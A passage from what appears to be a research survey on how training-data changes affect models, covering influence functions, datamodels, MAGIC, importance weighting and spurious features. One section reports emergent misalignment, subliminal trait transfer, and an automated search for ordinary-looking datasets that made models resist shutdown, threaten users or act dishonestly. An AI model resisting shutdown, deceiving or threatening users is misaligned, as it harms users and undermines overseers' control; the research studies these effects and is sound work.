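Koh and Liang obtained good influence estimates for one small deep network, with about 2,600 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this result held for other deep networks. They began with networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, trained on measurements of 150 iris flowers. They removed a training example, continued training from the old weights, and compared the change in a test loss with the estimated change.

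Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. The rank correlation between estimated and actual changes fell considerably in deeper networks. Widening the layer in a network with a single hidden layer from 8 to 50 units also reduced the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56. With five units in that layer, the correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the retraining results were noisy.

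In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suggested that the apparent fragility might come from the method used to check the estimates. When they continued training a larger network after removing data, its test loss jumped sharply, a sign that it had left its original minimum. They also showed that the estimated effects could have large errors in size even when the rank correlation was 0.85.

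The reply's iris test is limited because it retrained only the last layer after each removal, so the learned features could not change. Results were also poor for larger networks on images of digits and objects, where only the smallest network had a significant correlation. The reply weakens the claim that width and depth cause the problem, but it doesn't give developers of large networks a reason to trust the estimates.

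Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions give good answers to a different question. They divided the gap between the estimate and cold-start retraining into five parts:

- the difference between a cold and a warm start
- the effect of damping, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones
- the effect of stopping training before it reaches a minimum, so that retraining also improves the fit to other examples
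- the error from treating a curved response as a straight line
- the error from calculating H⁻¹g only approximately

In logistic regression with a penalty, all five were small. In the neural networks they tested, the first three accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target that leaves those three out, the proximal Bregman response. For the squared error, it consists of the weights w that minimize:

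(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − f(xᵢ, ŵ))² − εL(z, w) + (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²

Here ŵ stands for the trained weights and z for the example to remove. The first term keeps the predictions close to the old ones, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to ŵ. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the changes in test loss from removing 20 different examples, for networks trained on a tenth of a handwritten-digit dataset.

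| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples per network, the individual figures are uncertain, but the overall pattern is clear. Bae and colleagues note that the new target is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But the first column is the relevant one for a developer who plans to delete an example and retrain from scratch, and its correlations are close to zero.

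Many researchers have since adopted the new target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the reformulation as a way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its estimates for groups of examples against this target instead of against retraining on the changed data. A developer who reads that an influence method is accurate therefore needs to know which target it was tested against.

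### Predicting a network from its training set

Another approach treats training as a black box and learns how it responds. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, chose a test image, trained networks on many random subsets of the data, and recorded each network's margin on that image, meaning its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

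margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if training example i was in the subset and 0 if not, so θᵢ is the estimated effect of including it. The fit uses least squares with a penalty that sets many of the θᵢ to zero, because most training examples should have little effect on a given image.

For subsets not used in the fit, the predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the true margins, each averaged over 100 networks trained on the same subset. A linear model can therefore predict the average result of training a deep network, even though the network itself is far from linear. The predictions also correlated with the results when Ilyas and colleagues chose which examples to remove. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they could make the network misclassify the image by removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training examples.

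This takes a great deal of computation. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on subsets containing half of CIFAR-10, and 1.5 million on subsets containing a tenth. Each network trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight would need more than a week for all 300,000. The same networks can be used for every test image, but a developer who changed the network's design would have to train them all again.

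A sum of separate effects also misses cases where examples matter jointly, such as when either of two near-duplicates is enough to teach the network a fact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) adds such interactions. In a test where a model learned factual associations, this raised the share of variation explained on new subsets from 0.579 to 0.668, which still left about a third unexplained.

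### Following the whole training run

A datamodel predicts what would happen on average if someone trained a new network. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, wanted to predict how one particular network would have turned out with different data. They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(prediction − result)²] = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result

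A better method can reduce the first part, but the second comes from the randomness of training. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the starting weights and the data order. The result F then depends only on how much each training example counts, with cᵢ = 1 for normal inclusion and cᵢ = 0 for removal. Near the original dataset:

F(c) ≈ F(1) + Σ (∂F/∂cᵢ)(cᵢ − 1)

These derivatives are also influence functions, but calculating them does not require a convex loss or training to reach a minimum. Training is a sequence of update steps, and the chain rule can trace each example's effect through all of them. MAGIC works backwards from the final test loss, adding up what each example contributed at each step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) had earlier approximated this calculation. Following the actual training run can account for step sizes and when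 an example appeared, which the classical formula leaves out.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with MAGIC's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image network on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. Its accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because F is curved and the prediction follows a straight line.

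MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each prediction the developer wants to study, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that needs fewer passes. SPELL runs each pass on a combination of test cases and estimates the individual effects from the results. The paper reports tests with 500 test cases on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned on children's stories. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated effects and those of actual retraining.

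| Method | Backward passes | Images, 1% removed | Images, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With a fifth of the passes, SPELL was about half as accurate as MAGIC on images. Both methods did better on the stories, possibly because fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so the features change less.

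MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slightly larger change to the data has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adjusting them can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps before the analysis begins is often enough to make the remaining training smooth, but MAGIC then can't account for the data used in those steps.

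The tests also removed examples at random, whereas someone correcting a bias would usually remove similar ones, such as all the loan decisions from one office. Gunn (2026) warns in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that adding up individual effects may fail in such cases, as it can in linear regression.

Gunn's alternative also uses higher derivatives, which capture how examples interact, and estimates them from random combinations. Developers can make its error as small as they like by using more computation, and halving the error takes roughly four times as much. The proof assumes that the higher derivatives shrink quickly enough, and Gunn has checked this only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

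### Choosing examples and choosing the change

Deleting the training examples that matter most for a behaviour may not be the best way to change that behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of examples from the choice of how to change them by selecting examples once and then changing them in several ways. They fine-tuned four open-weight language models with one to seven billion weights, and studied whether the models declined to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

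Luo and colleagues used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and either deleted these examples, doubled their weight in the loss, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Some rewritten answers were refusals, and others were attempts to answer. After each change, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

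Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the estimate. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples worked in both directions, as models declined more often after training on answers that declined and less often after training on answers that did not. The effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples, so the influence ranking was useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though it did not reliably predict the effect of reweighting them.

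Part of the explanation is that reweighting can only strengthen or weaken an example's existing effect. One selected question asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compared them anyway. Deleting this example only stops the model from learning from the bad answer, while rewriting it also gives the model a good answer to learn from. Relabelling has a similar advantage over removal in logistic regression. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the new answers, examples that had scored as harmful scored as helpful.

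They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in the largest model. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified model had a safety score of 0.792. The table shows the score after three changes that should have raised it.

| Change | Influence-selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the weight of "helpful" examples | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Deleting "harmful" examples | 0.784 | 0.763 |
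| Rewriting "helpful" examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 |

Selection mattered less for answers rewritten to make the model comply. On the same prompts, the score fell to 0.334 with selected examples and 0.346 with random ones, but on another benchmark the selected examples had a clearly larger effect.

The side effects also differed between the two behaviours. For unanswerable questions, the largest changes were in the types of question that Luo and colleagues targeted, and they found no substantial loss of general ability. For dangerous requests, the rewriting that raised the safety score to 0.880 also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Its score on a test of over-refusal fell from 0.516 to 0.252, whereas rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.504.

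## Why can a data change do too little or too much in a deep network?

When Luo and colleagues doubled the weight of selected training examples, their language models changed little, and not always in the intended direction. Other researchers had the opposite problem. When they trained a model on a few examples about one subject, its behaviour on other subjects also changed.

### Importance weighting

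A developer's training data often differ from the cases the model will meet in use. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each example's loss by a weight ωᵢ:

R(w) = (1/n) Σ ωᵢ L(zᵢ, w)

The standard weight for an example is how common that kind of example is where the model will be used, divided by how common it is in the training data (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). Suppose 900 of a lender's 1,000 training records come from one region and 100 from another, but future applicants will come equally from both. The weights are then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the first region and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the second, so each region contributes half of the total weight.

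For a simple linear model, the developer can calculate the result of a data change. The logistic regression with only a constant predicted an 80% chance of repayment because 80 of its 100 borrowers had repaid. If each default gets a weight of 4, the 20 defaults count as much as the 80 repaid loans, and the predicted probability falls to exactly 50%.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether deep networks respond in the same way. They trained an image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they no longer had a clear effect.

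The differently weighted networks also tended to give the same label to the same image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% is based on majority votes among nine networks, which makes agreement more likely. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment with three seeds and found that the effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 passes.

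Many developers stop training long before this happens. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, and with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four, so they may see a clear effect from the weights, but its size will depend on when they stop.

### The widest-margin boundary

The explanation comes from a proof about linear models. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when logistic regression is trained on separable data without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent converges to the widest-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples.

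An example's margin m is its score if its label is positive, and minus its score if its label is negative. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. If the data are separable, some set of weights gives every example a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so training never reaches a minimum and the weights keep growing.

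As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. If two examples have margins of 2 and 4, the nearer one has about 7 times the loss of the other. Once the weights are five times as large, the margins are 10 and 20, and the nearer one has about 22,000 times the loss. The nearest examples then almost entirely determine how the boundary moves.

Multiplying an example's loss by ω has the same effect as reducing its margin by a fixed amount:

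ω e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log ω))

For a weight of 10, the reduction is 2.3, which matters when margins are around 2 but becomes negligible as they grow. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler explanation. Giving an example a weight of 10 is equivalent to including ten copies of it, and copies in the same place do not move the widest-margin boundary.

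For example, suppose a model with the score wx + b has one negative training example at x = −1 and one positive example at x = 1. The developer gives the positive example a weight of 10. If the loss is e^(−m), where m is the margin, and training starts from w = b = 0 with very small steps, the margin is log(1 + 2t) for the negative example and log(1 + 20t) for the positive one, where t is the number of steps times the step size.

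| Training time t | Margin of negative example | Margin of positive example | Position of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 3.04 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 5.30 | 7.60 | −0.18 |
| 10,000 | 9.90 | 12.21 | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.51 | 16.81 | −0.07 |

Without the importance weight, the boundary would stay at 0, halfway between the examples. The weight first pushes the boundary towards the negative example, and then the boundary slowly drifts back. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the widest-margin solution generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the training time, so halving the distance means roughly squaring the training time.

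### Which models lose the effect

Importance weights stop mattering when a model can fit all its training data, and this can happen even in a linear model. Vo compared logistic regression with a network that had one hidden layer. On data that a straight line could separate, both models ended at the boundary with the widest margin, regardless of the importance weights. On two interlocking crescents, which no straight line can separate, the importance weights still affected the final logistic regression model but not the final predictions of the network, which separated the crescents.

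Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear model is trained on separable data, weighting the examples changes only the speed of training. Extra weight on the examples nearest the boundary can make it faster. When the data are not separable, the weights also help determine the solution. They usually don't have this effect in deep networks, which can fit almost any training set. When Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of their cat and dog pictures the wrong label, the network still fitted every picture, and the weights still made little difference.

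The proof for deep networks needs further assumptions. Xu and colleagues consider networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. This rules out the constants that most networks add in each layer. As the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of such a network approaches the widest possible, whatever the importance weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study gradient descent without a penalty and prove only that it approaches a solution that meets the necessary conditions for a widest margin. A network can have several such solutions, and importance weights might still influence which one gradient descent approaches.

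Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, reach a similar conclusion for the squared error by a different argument. Each step of gradient descent on a linear model adds multiples of the training inputs to its weights. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, training can reach only one set of weights that fits every label. The model trained only on point C, starting from (0, 0), would therefore still end at (1/2, 1/2) if C's loss were multiplied by 10.

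The same holds if the importance weights change during training, as long as they settle at values above zero. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear models on fixed features. The extension is therefore weaker evidence about networks that learn new features from the data.

### Keeping the weights effective

A penalty on large weights stops the margins from growing without limit, so an importance weight keeps some of its effect. Byrd and Lipton confirmed this with the usual L2 penalty, which applies to squared weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the weights in this way and did not restore the effect. In a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passed between layers, the importance weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes. This effect vanished when the researchers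 removed the normalisation, but they could not explain exactly why.

These remedies are hard to control. If a developer chooses a weight of 5 because one region is under-represented, the size of the correction also depends on the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton know of no principled way to set the penalty. Vo found that an L2 penalty restored the weights' effect when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. When one class was much smaller, the weights did not correct the imbalance even with the penalty.

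Stopping early works because importance weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Ordinary training separated the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With importance weights, the network was learning all four about equally well by step 70.

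They explain this with a simplified network, the product of two matrices, in which the time needed to learn a distinction is:

T ∝ 1/(σλ)

Here σ measures how strongly the distinction appears in the training labels, and λ is the effect of the importance weights, which equals 1 when no weights are used. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, σ is √R times larger for a distinction between common classes than for one between rare classes. With R = 10, the network takes about 3.2 times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the times equal, but the final model is the same with or without them.

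Wang and colleagues instead replace the loss e^(−m) with one that falls more slowly for large margins, such as 1/m. In the example with two points, the margins then approach a fixed ratio of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, instead of a fixed difference. The boundary settles at −0.37, and further training does not move it. In tests with neural networks, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy. The weights also lose their effect with the squared error, so not every change of loss helps.

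### Spurious features and larger models

Importance weighting is a common way to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the background to the bird's habitat. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background will misclassify many of these birds, even if its average accuracy is high.

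The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. They tried to raise it with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group:

minimize over w: max over g (average loss on group g)

During training, group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. The table compares its worst-group test accuracy with that of ordinary training on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few men have blond hair.

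| Dataset | Training setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

In the standard setting, both methods fitted nearly every training image, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce in the worst group. A strong penalty or early stopping forced the model to make some training errors, which ordinary training concentrated in the small groups and group DRO did not. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO brings no improvement in the standard setting, but even there it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 percentage points. On a third dataset, of sentence pairs, early stopping helped but the strong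 penalty did not.

Larger models can make the problem worse. A follow-up, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), weighted each group equally in the loss and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

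The Waterbirds part of this experiment used logistic regression, a linear model, on random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. With 90 combinations, the model's worst-group error was 26.6%. Once it had enough combinations to fit the training data perfectly, that error was never below 42.4%. A linear model can also lose this kind of control if it has enough features.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models rely on the background because this leaves fewer examples to memorize. A model that uses the background has to memorize the few birds in the wrong habitat, while one that uses the bird's appearance has to memorize every bird that is hard to recognize, which may be many more. Memorizing requires larger weights, and the widest-margin solution fits the data with the smallest weights. In simulations, large models did worse on the rare groups only when those groups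 were small enough and the spurious feature was informative enough.

Deleting examples can work where reweighting fails, because deletion can move the widest-margin boundary. Equalising group sizes in CelebA by deleting images from the larger groups left only 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, and their average errors were almost the same. Reweighting can still be useful when a developer retrains only the last layer, because there are fewer weights to fit. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses this case.

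### Effects on unrelated subjects

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, usually on a small new dataset. In logistic regression, one gradient step on an example x with label y changes the score of another case x′ by:

Δz(x′) = −α(p − y)(x · x′)

Here α is the step size and p is the predicted probability for x. If the two cases share no features, x · x′ is zero and the score of x′ does not change. A classifier that counts words, for instance, will not change its score for a review that shares no words with the new training reviews, unless the constant changes. In a deep network, the gradients of the output take the place of the features:

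Δf(x′) ≈ −α(p − y)(∇f(x) · ∇f(x′))

The network uses many of the same weights to process both inputs, so this product can be large even if the inputs seem unrelated. A developer can't estimate it by reading the two texts.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found what they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, the models behaved badly even in conversations unrelated to programming. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several similar discoveries. Training a model on outdated bird names led it to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. A dataset of business skills, which Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, made that model more dishonest, and this was discovered only after release.

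Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that never mention it. For example, a "teacher" model that prefers a particular animal generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them acquires the same preference. Later researchers tried something similar with ordinary text, instructing a teacher to hold a certain view, collecting its short answers to general questions, and removing every answer that hinted at the view. Students trained on the remaining answers could still acquire the view.

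A related method starts from existing data and keeps the examples with the highest values of:

log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

This is how much more likely the teacher is to give answer y to question x when it also has the instruction s. Each selected answer may be only slightly more likely with the instruction, but a student that trains on many of them can learn the trait. Researchers disagree about why such effects occur. One theory is that training moves a model towards a persona that would plausibly have written the new examples. Other researchers attribute the effects to the geometry of the model's internal activity, or to ordinary learning from the data.

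### Searching for surprising datasets

Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. Each dataset had about 150 questions and answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on each dataset and tested the result with 75 to 96 prompts, most of which did not mention the target behaviour.

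One evolutionary search method had a language model repeatedly rewrite descriptions of the most successful datasets. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrote the answers in real training data. The researchers also used the two methods from work on subliminal learning. Together, these methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. When a different language model judged the responses again, 6,575 of the datasets still raised the target behaviour above its rate in the original model. The examples in one dataset were everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the fine-tuned model answered criticism with repeated apologies.

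The researchers then fine-tuned five other models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, on each dataset. 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five models. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect three language models had all predicted, and 53% for those whose effect none had predicted.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers also tried to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets, choosing from the eight behaviours. Many datasets caused more than one behaviour, so the table gives the share of correct answers under two scoring rules.

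| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 | 86% | 57% |

When GPT-5.6, a language model, missed the target, it usually chose resisting shutdown, a behavior that 67% of these datasets caused. Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning made the model more willing to discuss the subject, where it had previously given standard disclaimers. If so, some of the effects may come from fine-tuning in general. Comparing each model only with its original version can't rule this out.

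The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same data again. The researchers also searched specifically for datasets with side effects, so their results don't tell us how often ordinary training data has them. Still, the results show that a developer can read every example in a dataset and fail to foresee what it will do.

### When the effect stays on topic

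A small data change does not always affect unrelated subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits in which a group of volunteers added information about animal welfare to 115 articles. Many of the edits were about companies, for example about a restaurant chain's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The researchers asked whether such text influences language models and whether the influence extends beyond animal welfare.

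They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 118 of the edited passages and 118 other Wikipedia passages. Then they used MAGIC, the method that traces influence through a whole training run, to find which passages mattered most for 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same companies and people. They repeated this with five training orders. For the animal-welfare queries, the ten most influential passages were all edited ones in every order. For the general queries, between four and six of the ten were edited, about what chance would give.

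The edits' average advantage in influence over the other passages was 6 to 30 times smaller for general queries than for animal-welfare queries, but it was still statistically significant in four of the five runs.

Brazilek and colleagues also fine-tuned separate models on the two sets of passages and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on other text |
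|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on other passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model became much better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on and slightly worse at predicting the other kind. Because the other passages had nothing to do with animals, the experiment can't show whether these edits mattered more than other text about animal welfare would have. The researchers, who are affiliated with animal-welfare organisations, argue that the edits have already influenced the largest commercial models, but they did not test any of those models.

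They also measured how well the models predicted text, not how the models answered questions. Their general queries were about things like how many stores a supermarket has. A change in honesty or in willingness to accept shutdown, like those in the search for surprising datasets, would probably not have shown up.

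## What do comparisons across model families show?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of model at a time, and each changed the data differently. To compare kinds of model fairly, researchers need to test each kind with the same edit and measure the same results. They have done this for a few kinds of edit, and linear models do not always do better.

### One rule, three kinds of model

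Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, compared how well models follow a new rule. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". For example, a lender might lower the age at which it approves loans before it has any records of lending to younger applicants. FROTE is an algorithm that turns such rules into training examples:

1. If the user allows it, FROTE first relabels or deletes the existing examples that contradict the rule.
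2. It selects examples that meet the rule's conditions. If there are too few, it ignores some of the conditions until it has enough.
3. It creates a new example from each selected one and its five most similar neighbours. Each number lies between the values of the selected example and one neighbour, and each category is the most common one among the neighbours. The new example must meet all the rule's conditions, and the rule supplies its label.
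4. It retrains the model and keeps the new examples only if the model's combined score improves.

FROTE repeats the last three steps up to 200 times, or until it has added half as many examples as the original data contained.

The combined score has two parts. Rule agreement measures the wanted change, as the share of cases covered by the rule for which the model predicts the required class. Outside performance measures side effects, as the model's F1 score on all other cases. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and missed cases.

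Alkan and colleagues tested logistic regression and two models built from decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by sorting a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, while LightGBM adds them up, with each tree trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows results averaged over eight public datasets.

| Model | Data added, as a share of the original | Change in rule agreement | Change in outside performance |
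|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 16.2% | +0.108 | −0.010 |
| Random forest | 0.4% | +0.024 | 0.000 |
| LightGBM | 1.1% | +0.035 | 0.000 |

Logistic regression needed far more new data and lost more performance on cases the rule didn't cover. Its agreement with the rule also increased the most, probably because the relabelling that came first in these runs had raised it less. The results varied widely between runs.

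The shape of the rules is a likely reason for the difference. A rule such as "under 29, single and earning over $150,000" describes a box in feature space. A tree can separate that box with three splits and give it a new prediction. Logistic regression has to tilt or shift one flat boundary, which also moves the boundary for people outside the box. The comparison therefore somewhat favours trees, since a rule has the same form as a path through a tree.

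The study includes no deep network. It also doesn't test whether the effect of each batch of examples can be predicted, because FROTE measures that effect by retraining the model.

### Comparisons that include deep networks

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used the same edited data for linear models and deep networks. They paid people to rewrite film reviews to express the opposite opinion without making unnecessary changes. A model that relies on a film's genre, for instance, will misclassify many rewritten reviews, because the genre stays the same while the opinion changes.

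The researchers added 1,707 rewritten reviews to the training data of five models. Two were linear models based on word counts: a support vector machine and naive Bayes, which derives each word's weight from how often it appears in each class. The other three were deep networks: a Bi-LSTM (which reads text in both directions), a similar network with pretrained ELMo word features, and BERT. The table shows their accuracy on rewritten test reviews.

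| Model | 1,707 original reviews | With rewritten reviews added | 19,000 original reviews | With rewritten reviews added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 51.0% | 87.3% | 60.9% | 76.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 47.3% | 91.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Bi-LSTM | 55.7% | 92.0% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| ELMo | 66.7% | 92.0% | 64.3% | 84.6% |
| BERT | 82.2% | 95.1% | 88.3% | 93.9% |

When half of the training reviews were rewritten, all five models learned to handle rewritten reviews. When only 8% were rewritten, the gains ranged from about 6 points for naive Bayes and BERT to 20 for ELMo, with the support vector machine in between, though BERT had less room to improve. Whether a model was linear or deep did not determine how much it improved. Accuracy on the original reviews did not fall for any model.

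The linear models did make the change easier to explain. Before the edit, words such as "romantic" and "horror" had some of the largest weights in the support vector machine. Afterwards, they no longer predicted the opinion. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) reports a similar comparison with automatically rewritten examples, in which logistic regression and an LSTM network showed very similar trends.

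Wrong labels can also have similar effects in very different models. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled photographs as animals or objects, but labelled 30% of the cats "object". They trained a deep network until it fitted every label. On new photographs, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and handled other animals largely as before, although the labels did not mark which animals were cats.

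Decision trees trained on DNA sequences reproduced label errors in the same way. So did kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples, when trained on handwritten digits. A developer could therefore have predicted how often these models would make the new error, but not on which cases. The result requires a model that fits every training label and can learn to distinguish the affected group from the others. It did not hold for a simpler network that confused cats with dogs, or for a network whose training ended early.

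Nakkiran and Bansal drew their test cases from the same source as their training data, whereas in the fine-tuning experiments, a narrow dataset changed a language model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

### Changing one prediction and no others

Flexible models have a clear advantage when a developer wants to make a single exception. Suppose the developer lists m cases and puts their features in a table Φ, with one row per case. If a linear model's weights change by Δw, its scores change by ΦΔw. To change the score of case i by δ and leave the others alone, the developer needs:

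ΦΔw = δeᵢ

Here eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. The equation has a solution for every case if no row of Φ is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many features as cases. If a scorecard has ten features and the list of cases has a thousand entries, usually no case's score can change without changing another's.

Let u be the part of case i's features that no weighted sum of the other rows can reproduce. The smallest edit that works is:

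Δw = δu / ‖u‖²

For point C in the earlier example, u is zero, but adding the feature x₁x₂ makes it (0, 0, 1). The developer can then lower the third weight by 1, which lowers C's prediction by 1 without affecting A or B. But the edit can still change predictions for unlisted cases. For a new case with features (2, 1), x₁x₂ is 2, so the prediction falls by 2.

The same equation applies to a small weight edit in a deep network, with gradients in place of features. A network with millions of weights can have independent gradients for many thousands of cases. This advantage comes from the number of independent features, so a linear model with enough of them has it too. A deep network's gradients also change with the weights, so the calculation is approximate for larger edits.

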